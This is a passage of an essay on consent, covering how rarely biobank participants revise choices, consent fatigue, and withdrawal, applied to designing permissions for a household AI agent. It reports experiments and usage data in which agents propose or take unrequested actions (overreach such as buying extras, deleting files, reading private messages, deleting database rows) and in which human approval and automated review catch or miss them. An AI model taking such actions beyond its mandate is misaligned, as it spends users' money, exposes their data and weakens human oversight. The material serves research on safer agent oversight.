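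The reply succeeds if Maria has knowingly switched prediction on, has chosen what it is used for, and can see what it decided. In that case she has given a form of broad consent, and software makes the later choices. Claude's approval of an email draft under "Needs approval" did not meet these conditions, because the user had chosen to be asked. Even if Maria agrees to it, prediction is a poor way to decide whether to send a passport number to a new website, because correcting the predictor afterwards will not get the number back.

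## Do people use the power to revise?

A standing rule stays accurate only if the person who set it corrects it. Several health studies that use dynamic consent have counted how often participants do this, and most of the counts are close to zero.

### Counts from five projects

Mascalzoni and colleagues report on CHRIS, the South Tyrol study, which has the longest record. RUDY is a British study of rare diseases, mainly of the bones, joints and blood vessels. Its participants fill in questionnaires on the same website that holds their consent options. *The RUDY study platform* (Javaid, Forestier-Zhang and colleagues, 2016) covers roughly the study's first two years, and *The practice of active patient involvement in rare disease research using ICT* (Hamakawa, Kogetsu and colleagues, 2021) describes a Japanese version. The other two counts come from Australia, where researchers first tried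 the CTRL platform with heart patients, then adapted it for Mackenzie's Mission, a project that screened couples for genetic conditions they might pass on to their children.

| Project | People whose choices the researchers tracked | Longest follow-up | People who later changed a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHRIS | 13,389 | About seven years | 22 (0.2%) |
| RUDY | 380 | About two years | 2 (0.5%); one more withdrew |
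| RUDY JAPAN | 23 | About two years | 0 |
| CTRL pilot | 91 | About two years | 0 |
| Mackenzie's Mission, online portal | 4,081 | About three years | 272 (6.7%) |

The 22 people who changed their answers in CHRIS made 33 changes. Fourteen concerned whether the study should tell them about health findings, and eight concerned their data and samples after death or incapacity. Only nine were about sharing data outside the study. Half of the changes came within 18 days of consent, when people were probably having second thoughts about the original decision. The latest came after 2,069 days, more than five and a half years. The total is low partly because people can revise only five answers, two of which are to parts of the same question and none of which is about the subject of the research.

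The CTRL pilot gives the closest view of what people do with an account. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) covers 600 patients and relatives who had already agreed to genome sequencing, so CTRL was an optional extra. Staff offered an account to 226 people around the time they joined, and 35 of them (15.5%) registered. The team later emailed 474 people, including 121 who had not registered after the first offer, and 56 (11.8%) registered.

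Website records covered 86 of the 91 users. Of these, 67 (78%) logged in once, usually long enough to answer the consent questions. Nobody opened the page for contacting the researchers, and one person looked at the news page. Between March 2020 and July 2022, nobody returned to change a choice.

In the pilot, 58 users had asked for an email whenever the study shared their data for new research. By the time the results appeared, 50 of them had received at least one, and none had logged back in to restrict the sharing or stop the emails. Haas and colleagues count this as evidence against consent fatigue, but people who never read the emails would not have logged in either. The group is also small. Even if 2% of people normally logged back in after such an email, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that nobody in a group of 50 did.

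ATHENA, the Queensland platform, seems to have done much better, since 75% of the people who agreed to receive a link logged on. Staff randomly selected 99 people from a group who had agreed to future contact, and reached 67 of them by phone. Of those, 59 agreed to receive the link and 44 logged on. Twenty-five of the 44 agreed to share their contact details with a long COVID study.

Xiong and colleagues point out that their staff had phoned these people and set up their accounts, whereas CTRL users had to register themselves and answer far more questions. The ATHENA test also measured recruitment rather than revision. People logged on to answer one new invitation, and the researchers did not track whether anyone later changed their answer.

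### What people did in Mackenzie's Mission

Mackenzie's Mission enrolled couples between November 2019 and March 2022, and the analysis covers 18,212 people. On an optional page, participants could answer ten questions about future research, seven of them about which organisations could use their samples and data and for what purposes. They could answer yes, no or unsure, and could change their answers until the portal closed.

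According to *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, 4,288 people (23.5%) answered at least one of these questions. The other 76.5% gave only broad consent, which was on a different page. A defender of broad consent might conclude that they preferred it.

However, whether people answered depended heavily on how the questions were presented. Most participants enrolled through the portal, where the page was an optional item on a dashboard, below the section for viewing test results. Of the 17,950 who enrolled this way without contacting staff about data, 22.6% made choices. Another 86 people, most of whom had run into technical problems, used a different system that led them through every page in turn. The questions were still optional, but 87.2% answered them. In an early group of 132 people who enrolled with a member of staff beside them, everyone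 answered.

Assignment to these routes was not random, and a group of 86 is small. But a gap of 65 percentage points is too large to explain by different preferences, and the portal's records support the simpler explanation. Of the portal users who made no choices, 91% had never opened the page. Among the 5,297 who did open it, 77% answered at least one question. The project's researchers accept that broad consent may not have been an active preference.

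The answers also suggest that many people would have set limits if they had been asked. Only 31% of those who answered said yes to all seven questions about organisations and purposes. About 78% would share their data with universities, but only 34% would share it with commercial organisations. 57.5% wanted to be told every time someone used their data.

People who sought out an optional page may have been unusually cautious. The group that enrolled with staff provides a rough check, because everyone in it answered. Its members said yes to 69% of the questions, compared with 66% across everyone who made choices. If the people who gave broad consent had similar views, most of them allowed at least one use they would not have approved separately.

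Of the 4,081 people who chose through the portal, 272 later changed something. They made 1,766 changes, typically seven each. This rate is about forty times the one in CHRIS, but 61% of the changes came within an hour of the person's first answer, so most were probably made during the same visit. Only 614 came after the first day. If the people who made those later changes each made the average number, there were about 95 of them, or a little over 2% of those who had chosen.

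Across all enrolment routes, people made 1,785 changes, and 80% of these replaced an "unsure" with a decision, 945 with yes and 484 with no. Undecided people more often settled on no for commercial use, and on yes for every other question. Only 251 changes, or 14%, took back a yes.

The changes clustered around two events. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people made 202 changes. Then, 92 days before the portal closed, the project emailed all participants to say that their choices would become final, and 43 people made 219 changes before the deadline. Both clusters were larger than chance would explain.

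People may have revised their answers after the test result without changing their opinion about sharing data. The result gave them a reason to log in, and the optional questions were just below it. Some may have been opening that page for the first time and correcting their answers as they went. The closure email is better evidence about revision because it told people directly that they had a last chance, but the 43 who responded were only 0.2% of the participants who received it.

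News of data breaches at other organisations had almost no effect. In September 2022 an Australian telecommunications company announced a large breach of personal data, and the researchers saw no activity in response. After news of a breach at a health insurer the next month, one person changed five answers, all to more restrictive ones.

### The rush to leave 23andMe

People withdrew in very large numbers when 23andMe, which sells DNA tests directly to consumers, filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025. The company held data on more than 15 million customers, over 80% of whom had agreed to let their data be used in research. The bankruptcy meant a new owner might soon control the data.

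By 2 May, more than 1.3 million customers had asked 23andMe to close their accounts and delete their genetic data (Archer, *23andMe Says 1.3M Customers Have Asked To Delete Data*, 2025). On 10 June, Joe Selsavage, the interim chief executive, told a congressional hearing that the number had reached about 1.9 million, "roughly 15 percent" of customers (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Securing Americans' Genetic Information*, 2025). Out of 15 million customers, 1.9 million is closer to 13%.

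Selsavage said customers had always been able to delete their data through their account settings. The bankruptcy gave many of them a reason to do so. About one in eight deleted their data in eleven weeks, compared with one in 600 who changed a choice in CHRIS over seven years.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of bankruptcy alone. Attackers obtained data from nearly seven million 23andMe profiles in 2023, so some customers already had a reason to distrust the company. Many customers had also received the ancestry report they paid for and lost little by leaving. CHRIS participants, by contrast, have a continuing relationship with a local study. Selsavage gave no figure for deletions in an ordinary quarter, so the size of the increase is unknown.

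Some customers had also acted on less alarming news. When 23andMe signed a research agreement with the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, it emailed all its customers a link. Anne Wojcicki, the company's co-founder and former chief executive, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that some of them responded by opting out of research, though she did not say how many. The notices in the CTRL pilot also concerned a specific company's use of people's own genetic data, but they brought nobody back. The difference may be the number of people contacted. Among millions of customers, even a response rate far below 1% would produce many withdrawals.

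### Contentment, inertia, forgetting or a power in reserve

People who don't change their choices may be content with them. If so, we would expect them to keep the same choices even if they visit the website often, and to give the same answers when asked again.

RUDY fits the first prediction. Its participants had regular reasons to log in, and adults who completed at least one questionnaire at the start completed about 70% of those due six months later. Yet only two of the 380 participants changed their consent. The EXCEED participants who saw no need for a dynamic consent interface were also content with what they had agreed to.

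The second prediction has less support. Mascalzoni and colleagues cite a survey that asked donors to a large DNA biobank whether relatives should have access to a donor's sample after the donor's death. The donors had already recorded a preference on this when they enrolled. Of the 1,164 who replied to the survey, 40% gave an answer inconsistent with their original one. An unchanged setting can therefore be a poor guide to what someone now wants.

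Among the donors whose answers differed, 94% had originally restricted access and were now comfortable with wider access. Only about 2% of all respondents had become more restrictive. On this question, the outdated records mostly kept samples from relatives whom the donors would now have allowed to have them, and rarely exposed donors to a use they had come to oppose. The survey covered only this question, and some people may never have had a firm view on it, so it does not establish that 40% of consent choices go out of date.

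Inertia would also keep the counts low, because people may want something different but never get around to finding the page. In that case, the position of the questions should matter a great deal, and it did in Mackenzie's Mission. But if inertia were strong, the email with a deadline should also have prompted many delayed changes, and it prompted only 43 people to act. Inertia is a much better explanation for why people fail to make a first choice than for why they fail to revise one.

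People may also forget that they gave consent. Many donors in the 2013 focus groups barely remembered doing so. If forgetting were the main obstacle, reminders should bring people back, but the notices in the CTRL pilot did not, and the closure email in Mackenzie's Mission had only a small effect. However, these messages may have gone to old addresses or been missed in crowded inboxes, and neither project reported how many people opened its emails. Haas and colleagues suggest interviewing users and people who declined an account, which would help distinguish people who are satisfied from those who forgot.

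Finally, people may keep the power to revise in reserve. Maria might never touch her settings while a university runs the biobank, but want to leave at once if a company buys it. This explanation predicts long quiet periods, followed by a burst of withdrawals when the risk changes. The 23andMe case fits it well, and so does a survey of patient panels by Muller and colleagues. *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse* reports that panel members favoured being able to manage their preferences as they changed. Because the survey posed a hypothetical case, it shows that people value the power but doesn't show whether they would use it.

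Almost any evidence can be made to fit this explanation, because whenever participants do nothing, a supporter can say that the right event has not happened yet. To make it testable, supporters have to name the events in advance. The evidence so far suggests that a change in who controls people's own data can matter a great deal, while a breach at an unrelated company hardly matters. Mascalzoni and colleagues expect participants to revise more as CHRIS grows and shares more data, a prediction that later counts could disprove.

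People rarely change their choices later, mostly because they are content with them or are keeping the power to revise in case they need it. Inertia explains much of their failure to make detailed choices in the first place. This record doesn't support the idea that participants steadily steer research from their accounts, and a biobank that relied on them to notice bad projects would be poorly protected. The accounts still have value despite low average use, because keeping the power to revise takes little effort and 1.9 million people eventually wanted to use theirs.

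Average use can also hide a minority who care a great deal about the settings. A service that removed its settings because few people used them would take them from the people who cared most. In Mackenzie's Mission, the couples who had contacted the team with questions about data were much less willing to share it than other participants. They were also more likely to use the settings. Of these 44 people, 43% completed the detailed choices through the portal, almost twice the rate among other portal users.

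### People the platforms leave out

Some of those who changed nothing may have wanted to make changes but been unable to. In *Testing and Practical Implementation* (2023), De Sutter, Geerts and colleagues watched 30 people in Belgium use a prototype consent website in three rounds of ten, and improved the design after each round. Eighteen were aged 60 to 79. In the first round, almost half of the participants withdrew from the whole study by mistake when asked to change a choice about data sharing.

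By the third round, people gave the tasks involving later contact and changes an average usability score of 71 out of 100, where anything above 68 is better than average. But De Sutter and colleagues concluded that people with few digital skills might be unable to use the site without help. Usability problems can make counts of revisions too low, because some people give up before changing anything, or too high, because others record a withdrawal they never intended.

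In a 2014 survey, CHRIS found that older participants were less comfortable with its digital platform. The CTRL pilot, however, found no difference in age or education between people who registered and people who did not. This is weak evidence that such platforms exclude nobody, because only 91 people registered and they were compared with people who had already joined a genomic study. The team could not examine ethnicity because the records were unreliable.

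Mackenzie's Mission has a similar limit. Its researchers say participants were generally too comfortable with technology for the project to test whether poor digital skills kept people out. About 40% of those who made detailed choices gave a bachelor's degree as their education level, compared with a national rate of 32%. The ATHENA team names poor technological and health literacy as barriers, and says it did not consult First Nations people or Queensland's other cultural and linguistic communities in detail while developing the platform. Most of the evidence about who can use these accounts therefore comes from people who had already obtained one.

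Help from a person seems to make deciding easier without pushing people towards yes. In Mackenzie's Mission, people who enrolled with staff beside them answered "unsure" to 2.5% of the questions, compared with 7.2% for those who used the portal without help. Their share of yes answers was only slightly higher than the overall figure. If someone finds an AI agent's settings hard to follow, a phone line staffed by people might help them more than a simpler screen.

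### When an agent should ask for a review

Maria sees her agent's work far more often than a donor sees a biobank's, so she may revise the agent's mandate more often. If the agent books the wrong train, she has an immediate reason to act, which a study of her blood doesn't give her. Still, the health evidence suggests that a design shouldn't depend on her visiting a settings page without such a reason.

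The software should ask Maria the questions with the most serious consequences while she sets up the agent. Mackenzie's Mission suggests that if an agent company puts spending limits and forbidden actions on an optional page, most people will never open it, so the company cannot treat the default as their preference. Maria should also be able to answer "not sure", which should keep the permission off. She may not know whether she wants the agent to reply to the school until she has seen a few of its drafts. The software could ask her that question again after two weeks without repeating the ones she has settled.

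Some later events should prompt a review because they change who holds the authority or what it covers. Maria's mandate already suspends a permission when the agent gets a new tool, model or provider. The 23andMe case suggests adding the provider's sale or bankruptcy to that list. Maria should be asked whether to continue, narrow or end the mandate before a new owner gets access to her email. She should not have to rely on the news to learn about the sale, since most such sales will get little coverage.

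It also makes sense to raise permissions when Maria is already looking at what the agent has done. In Mackenzie's Mission, people who went to a page for their test results found their choices there too. Similarly, when Maria cancels an order or corrects an email, the agent's software could show her the permission it acted under, with an option to narrow it. She would then have a case she understands to base her decision on. A monthly summary could do the same for permissions the agent has used for the first time or has not used at all.

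The software cannot know about every important change. If Maria and Luca separated, the agent might go on showing both of them the family calendar. It could look for signs of a separation in Maria's messages, but she might reasonably find that worse than the original problem. An expiry date or an occasional scheduled review would catch such changes without the agent watching for them. Listing examples in the review, such as a new job, home or partner, might help her notice which permissions no longer suit her.

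A provider also should not take silence after a notice as approval. None of the 50 people who received notices in the CTRL pilot logged in, and nobody knows how many read them. For low-stakes tasks, such as the usual grocery order, the agent could reasonably carry on if Maria does not reply. For a new owner or access to money, the permission should stop until she answers. Stopping will sometimes be inconvenient, as it was when her groceries failed to arrive, and none of these studies tested whether people would tolerate it.

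Given the mistakes in the Belgian test, the button for changing one permission should also look quite different from the one for ending the whole mandate, and Maria should be able to undo either action for a few days. If she is alarmed but has not decided what to change, a pause is a good first step because it stops the agent without changing her settings.

A company that relies on event-driven reviews must also expect many people to revoke access at the same time. Gazetteer SF's *23andme wont tell us how many people have asked*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some 23andMe customers got error messages when they tried to delete their data the day after the bankruptcy filing. The company should test its controls for a day when a tenth of its customers use them, even though few may do so in a normal month.

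## Does repeated asking produce judgement or habit?

A review of Maria's mandate protects her only if she thinks about the questions in it. Biobanks seldom ask often enough to strain anyone's attention. CHRIS participants answered twelve questions when they joined, then heard from the study occasionally over several years. Developers who approve each action of a coding agent make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic. If a biobank asked Maria about one new project a week, it would take almost a year to send her the fifty requests that a developer can receive in one session.

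### Consent fatigue in biobanks

Critics of dynamic consent often raise consent fatigue, but health researchers have mostly recorded people's worries about it and hardly measured its effects. The review by Lay and colleagues lists it as a challenge but does not track how attention changes as requests accumulate.

Many people in Ploug and Holm's Danish survey wanted a request before each commercial study, but nobody knows how carefully they would have answered the twentieth request. A biobank could find out by sending some participants a request every month and others one a year. It would also ask everyone to approve a kind of research they had earlier said they opposed, and count how many in each group approved it anyway. None of the five projects that counted revisions ran a test like this. When requests come months apart, people may also be more likely to forget what they agreed to than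 to tire of being asked, so agents are a better source of evidence on habit.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

For an experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

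The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the company's automated review, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Auto mode missed 116 commands in total, so testers caught about 5% of its misses. In this experiment, requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the share blocked only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

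Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like consent fatigue, although some of the decline may have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Fatigue is the smaller part of the problem, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Sending them fewer prompts would not have made them reliable reviewers. Some may have already picked up the habit of approving prompts in their ordinary work.

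There are reasons to discount the result. Anthropic sells the software that did better. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers protecting their own code might read more carefully. The dangers in the test were also obvious, which favours software built to detect them. The company's earlier test, on real cases of overreach, was harder in that respect, and the software missed 17% of them. But the gap between people and software was 75 percentage points, and these objections probably explain only part of it.

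Records of real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 flagged by its safety systems. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

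Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence that people approve without checking, because most prompts concern harmless commands and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The planted commands are much better evidence that people don't check.

By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than single actions. That is plausible, since a plan describes the work as a whole and users know what they want to achieve. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Nobody planted dangerous plans to test users, so the 39% does not measure how many bad plans they would catch.

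### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

A second experiment from August 2026 involved people more like Maria. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed data from 113 adults in the United States who did not work in software. The participants supervised an assistant through a scripted day that included email sorting, a trip to the airport and evening planning.

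The assistant proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, reading the user's bank transactions, and reading the user's private messages.

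One group approved or denied each action. In the automated review group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

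| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | Average time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142.1 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120.0 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 128.8 seconds, including setting the rules |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% CI 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (95% CI 3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead under all three designs.

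Random assignment covered only the first 100 submissions, and all later recruits joined the standing-rules group. Among the 94 first-wave participants kept in the analysis, the gap between the standing-rules group and the group that approved every action was still 25.0 points, so the late recruits did not produce the result.

The rules had so little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules stopped 31, the "allow" rules let 15 run, and the "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore personally approved 90% of the overreach that went ahead.

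Fatigue is a poor explanation for this, because the standing-rules group saw fewer prompts than the group that approved everything. Perhaps people who had set rules felt that the important protection was already in place, or perhaps a prompt they had requested seemed less suspicious. Yan did not collect participants' reasons. The approval rates also exaggerate the difference somewhat, because people who had chosen "never" for an action received no prompt for it, and they were probably the most likely to refuse. The comparison of overreach blocked avoids this problem because it includes everyone.

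For the private-information category, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and 10 chose "never", although neither action in the category was necessary for the day's tasks and "never" would have blocked only overreach. Participants could not know which requests would come, so keeping the decision open was reasonable. But they also hesitated when their views seemed settled. Before the task, everyone had answered questions about two examples in each category. In 22 cases, someone who later set rules had given both examples the same answer, either "allow" or "never", but they set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

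Participants in this group were also prompted about 56 overreach actions matching examples to which they had earlier answered "never", and they approved 24 of them. Some may have had good reason to change their minds once they saw the details. Others may have found it easier to refuse an imagined request than one from an assistant in the middle of a task.

The rules also saved little time. Participants spent about half a minute setting them and then about 98 seconds answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved everything. The saving of about 13 seconds was too small to distinguish from chance. Yan expects it to grow with longer use, because people set the rules only once.

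All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control. Feeling in control is a benefit, but it is poor evidence that someone is better protected. The same caution applies to the CHRIS survey, in which participants valued being able to change their consent.

### Why the two experiments rank people differently

Automated review did far better than people in the Anthropic experiment, but in the simulated day, people who reviewed every action themselves blocked slightly more overreach than those with automated review. Much of this reversal arose because the model in the simulated day could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions, and participants then approved nearly half of them.

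If the model had refused everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions: the ride to the airport, the removal of a promotional email and the deletion of a duplicate file. The software was therefore good at identifying doubtful actions in both experiments. The nearly six-point gap between the two human-approval groups is small compared with the margins of error that Yan reports for the other comparisons.

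People blocked about 60% of the overreach in one experiment but only 14% of the dangerous commands in the other. Differences in session length cannot explain most of this gap, since the coding testers were already missing most commands early on. Wording probably matters more. Most people can judge "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" at a glance, but a dangerous command may look much like a safe one, even to someone who writes software.

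The tasks also required different kinds of attention. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, so they had little else to do. The coding testers were trying to complete a project, and the prompts interrupted them. Bad requests were also much rarer in the coding study, which planted one command per session, while seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach. Someone who sees a doubtful request every few minutes has a reason to keep reading. Experience may matter too, because people without software backgrounds are less likely to have spent months approving an agent's commands.

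The two percentages also measure different things. The coding testers had no good reason to approve a destructive command, but a traveller might want $12 insurance. Yan counts an action as overreach if it goes beyond the assigned task, even if the participant welcomes it. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, and they were probably not all careless. Approving a public announcement of the trip is harder to defend, but about half of those who received that prompt under standing rules approved it.

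No experiment has separated these causes. A useful experiment would use plain-language requests in a much longer session and make overreach rare. Maria's situation combines features of both studies. Her prompts would be about ordinary purchases and messages, as in the simulated day, but she would answer them while doing something else, and most of the requests would be harmless. She would probably catch less than the 60% that people caught when supervising was their only task.

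### How developers describe their own attention

Interviews help explain what people are doing when they approve. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether the patterns were common. The 107 who continued to the questions about permissions could choose more than one answer.

About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said he "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Deadlines had a similar effect. One developer said he shipped code without reading it when he had three hours to deliver.

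People may overestimate their own care, and the sample came from professional contacts and online communities. Still, the answers suggest that developers check some requests more closely than others instead of no longer checking any. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly everyone was more comfortable with read-only access. This is sensible if the prompt makes serious requests easy to recognise, but the planted commands suggest that people miss them when dozens of prompts look alike.

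Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect tiredness or a deadline. This is another problem for systems that predict consent. A predictor trained on emails Maria approved while hurrying to catch a train would learn to approve more emails like them.

Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. One interviewee turned down several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to let people reject either a single action or the whole approach. If Maria denies a request to read one bank statement, she may also want the agent to stop looking for her balance in her email.

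### Renewal every 90 days

A system can ask on a fixed date instead of during the work, as open banking in Britain has done. Open banking lets customers share their bank account data with other companies, such as budgeting apps. Customers once had to log in again with their bank every 90 days, about the length of Maria's mandate, or the app would lose access.

Open Banking Expo reports that one trade association told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, that firms were losing 20% to 40% of their customers at the 90-day mark, when customers had to log in again. The FCA decided that the repeated login discouraged people from using open banking services, according to FStech's *UK watchdog scraps 90-day reauthentication rule for Open Banking*.

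In November 2021, the FCA replaced the bank login with a requirement that customers reconfirm their consent directly with the company using their data, as OBIE's *FCA publishes changes to 90-day reauthentication rules* (2021) explains. The FCA's *PS21/19* (2021) gave companies up to four months after the new rules took effect to comply. Companies still had to ask every 90 days, but customers no longer had to prove their identity to the bank each time.

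These figures show that expiry can alter many more permissions than an optional settings page does. Hardly anyone in CHRIS revised a choice, whereas a fifth or more of these customers may have lost a connection at a single deadline. But the estimate comes from a trade association whose members wanted the rule gone, and it does not separate customers who had finished with an app from those who forgot a password or postponed the login. A lapse is therefore no better evidence of judgement than an approval. Comparing losses before and after 2021 would help show how much the login itself contributed.

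Payments by AI agents have revived the subject. The British government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) accepts that strong authentication rules reduced fraud but calls the friction they caused burdensome. The government plans to revoke those regulations so that the FCA can set more flexible ones, and asks whether the rules on authentication and consent need updating for agents. In November 2026, the FCA said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

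The government also proposes a new right covering recurring payments that vary in amount. A payment company could lodge a mandate for a series of payments with the customer's bank. If Maria's mandate included a monthly cap, the bank could refuse anything above it without sending her a prompt, so the agent would have no chance to rush her into approving it.

### Which questions to put to Maria

The experiments suggest asking Maria about things she knows and the software doesn't. She knows whether she wants travel insurance, whether the family can travel that weekend, and how she wants to answer a teacher. She is less likely to know whether a website is fraudulent or a command will erase her files, so automated review should check for those risks and block the action when it finds one. Sending her every suspicious case for approval would lose much of the software's advantage, as it did in the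 simulated day.

For a task with several steps, the agent should ask about the plan first. Before booking the trip to Maria's parents, it could show her the dates, the trains, the total price, the refund terms and the companies that would receive the family's details. Optional extras, such as insurance, should be listed separately and stay unselected unless she chooses them. If the agent later departs from the plan, it should ask again. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, which supports a checkpoint before the agent pays.

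Jenkins and colleagues also suggest asking only when the agent leaves its expected path as one possible direction, but they say the right threshold remains an open question. No study gives a safe number of prompts per day. In a household like Maria's, a practical aim would be a few a week, with a rising number taken as a sign that her rules need changing. If she approves grocery orders every other day, the spending limit is probably too low or the list of shops too short.

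The settings page should also explain what "ask" commits Maria to. Yan recommends showing examples of the requests she would receive and estimating how often they would come. The page might show that "ask" means about eight questions a month for purchases, and that for private messages she may have to refuse the agent when she is busy. If she can't think of a task that needs the access, the suggested setting should be "never", with a one-time exception if such a task comes up.

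Yan also suggests that software could detect a pattern in repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. This conflicts with the warning that repeated approval may only reflect fatigue. The conflict is manageable if the software makes the proposal at a quiet moment, such as in the monthly summary, and shows Maria the messages she approved so she can judge the rule against them. If she ignores the proposal, the old rule should stay in place.

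Questions should require more effort when the stakes are higher. For highly sensitive decisions, Jenkins and colleagues suggest treating consent as a security measure that requires authentication instead of a yes-or-no click. The open banking losses show why this would be a bad way to renew a grocery order. A fresh login makes more sense when Maria gives the agent access to a new bank account or raises her spending ceiling, because it takes only an extra minute and she should rarely have to do it. For routine permissions, the renewal on 31 May would need only a short list of those the agent has used, each with a button to keep or end it. Permissions it has not used since March could expire.

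## Does withdrawal take effect?

Once Maria decides to end a permission, her decision still has to reach everyone acting on that permission. When she presses a button marked "withdraw", she could mean that they should make no new use of what she gave, stop work already under way, delete what they hold, or repair any harm.

The right to withdraw originally covered experiments on a person's body, so leaving had an immediate effect. *The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) traces the right to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors and let a person end an experiment if continuing seemed impossible to him. The Declaration of Helsinki later allowed people to withdraw at any time without reprisal. Under a 2003 UNESCO declaration, researchers should also handle a withdrawing person's genetic data and samples as she wishes. More cautious international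 guidelines from 2009 require researchers to stop collecting new data from someone who withdraws, but allow them to keep what they already have if they made this clear at the start.

### What biobanks deliver

UK Biobank, which recruited about 500,000 people, offers three ways to withdraw. Under "no further contact", it stops writing to a participant but keeps collecting her health records. Under "no further access", it also stops collecting those records. This name is easy to misread, because researchers can still use everything UK Biobank already has on her. Only "no further use" closes her data to future research, and UK Biobank then destroys her samples and information.

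Other programmes have similar options. The *Study protocol for the St James's Hospital, Tallaght University Hospital, Trinity College Dublin Allied Researchers' (STTAR) Bioresource for COVID-19* describes an Irish collection where, if a patient refuses further use, staff also ask outside researchers to destroy any material they have not used. Our Future Health's *How can I leave the programme?* describes a full withdrawal in which the British programme destroys samples and data except what it must keep for auditing and troubleshooting.

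The table compares the fullest withdrawal at four biobanks. The Canadian and Norwegian policies date from 2014.

| Biobank | New research | Work under way or finished | Samples and data in the biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | Stops | Finished analyses stay as they are | Destroyed, apart from some audit records and any sample remnants it cannot trace |
| CARTaGENE (Canada) | Stops | Current and finished studies keep what they have used | Closed to researchers |
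| HUNT (Norway) | Stops | Current projects keep coded data and samples | Deleted and destroyed |
| STTAR (Ireland) | Stops | Outside researchers are asked to destroy unused material; analysed results stay in use | Deleted and destroyed |

All four stop new research, but none includes a remedy for harm. If a leak harmed Maria, she would have to complain or sue, whether or not she stayed in the biobank.

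### Why blood is easier to recall than data

When a participant withdraws, staff can find their stored blood sample and destroy it. This does not delete the genetic data a laboratory has already read from the sample, which other laboratories can copy and merge with thousands of other records.

Correcting a large published study after one donor withdraws would give that donor almost no extra privacy. Suppose a study of 10,000 donors reports an average cholesterol level of 5.2, and Maria's level was 7.2. Without her, the average would be about 5.1998. Researchers also need to keep the original data so that others can check the result. The case for removal is stronger when a study is small or covers a rare disease, because even a summary may then help someone work out who took part.

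Copies of individual records are more worrying. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), approved researchers could download data to their own systems from 2012, and this remained the usual arrangement for much of the data until mid-2024. In April 2026, UK Biobank discovered that people at Chinese research institutions had exported participants' data from its newer online platform and offered it for sale. The data did not include names, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought it. The committee wants UK Biobank to remove downloaded copies from researchers "as far as possible" and audit the deletions. About 2,000 participants have fully withdrawn, and copies made before they left may still include their data.

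UK Biobank has more control when researchers work on the data on its platform instead of downloading it. According to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, researchers could choose from October 2025 to remove withdrawn participants' data from their projects. UK Biobank then announced that DNAnexus, the company running the platform, would begin enforcing removal on 1 April 2026. After at least two weeks' notice, researchers would lose access to the project's database and to certain files containing those participants' data until they completed an update.

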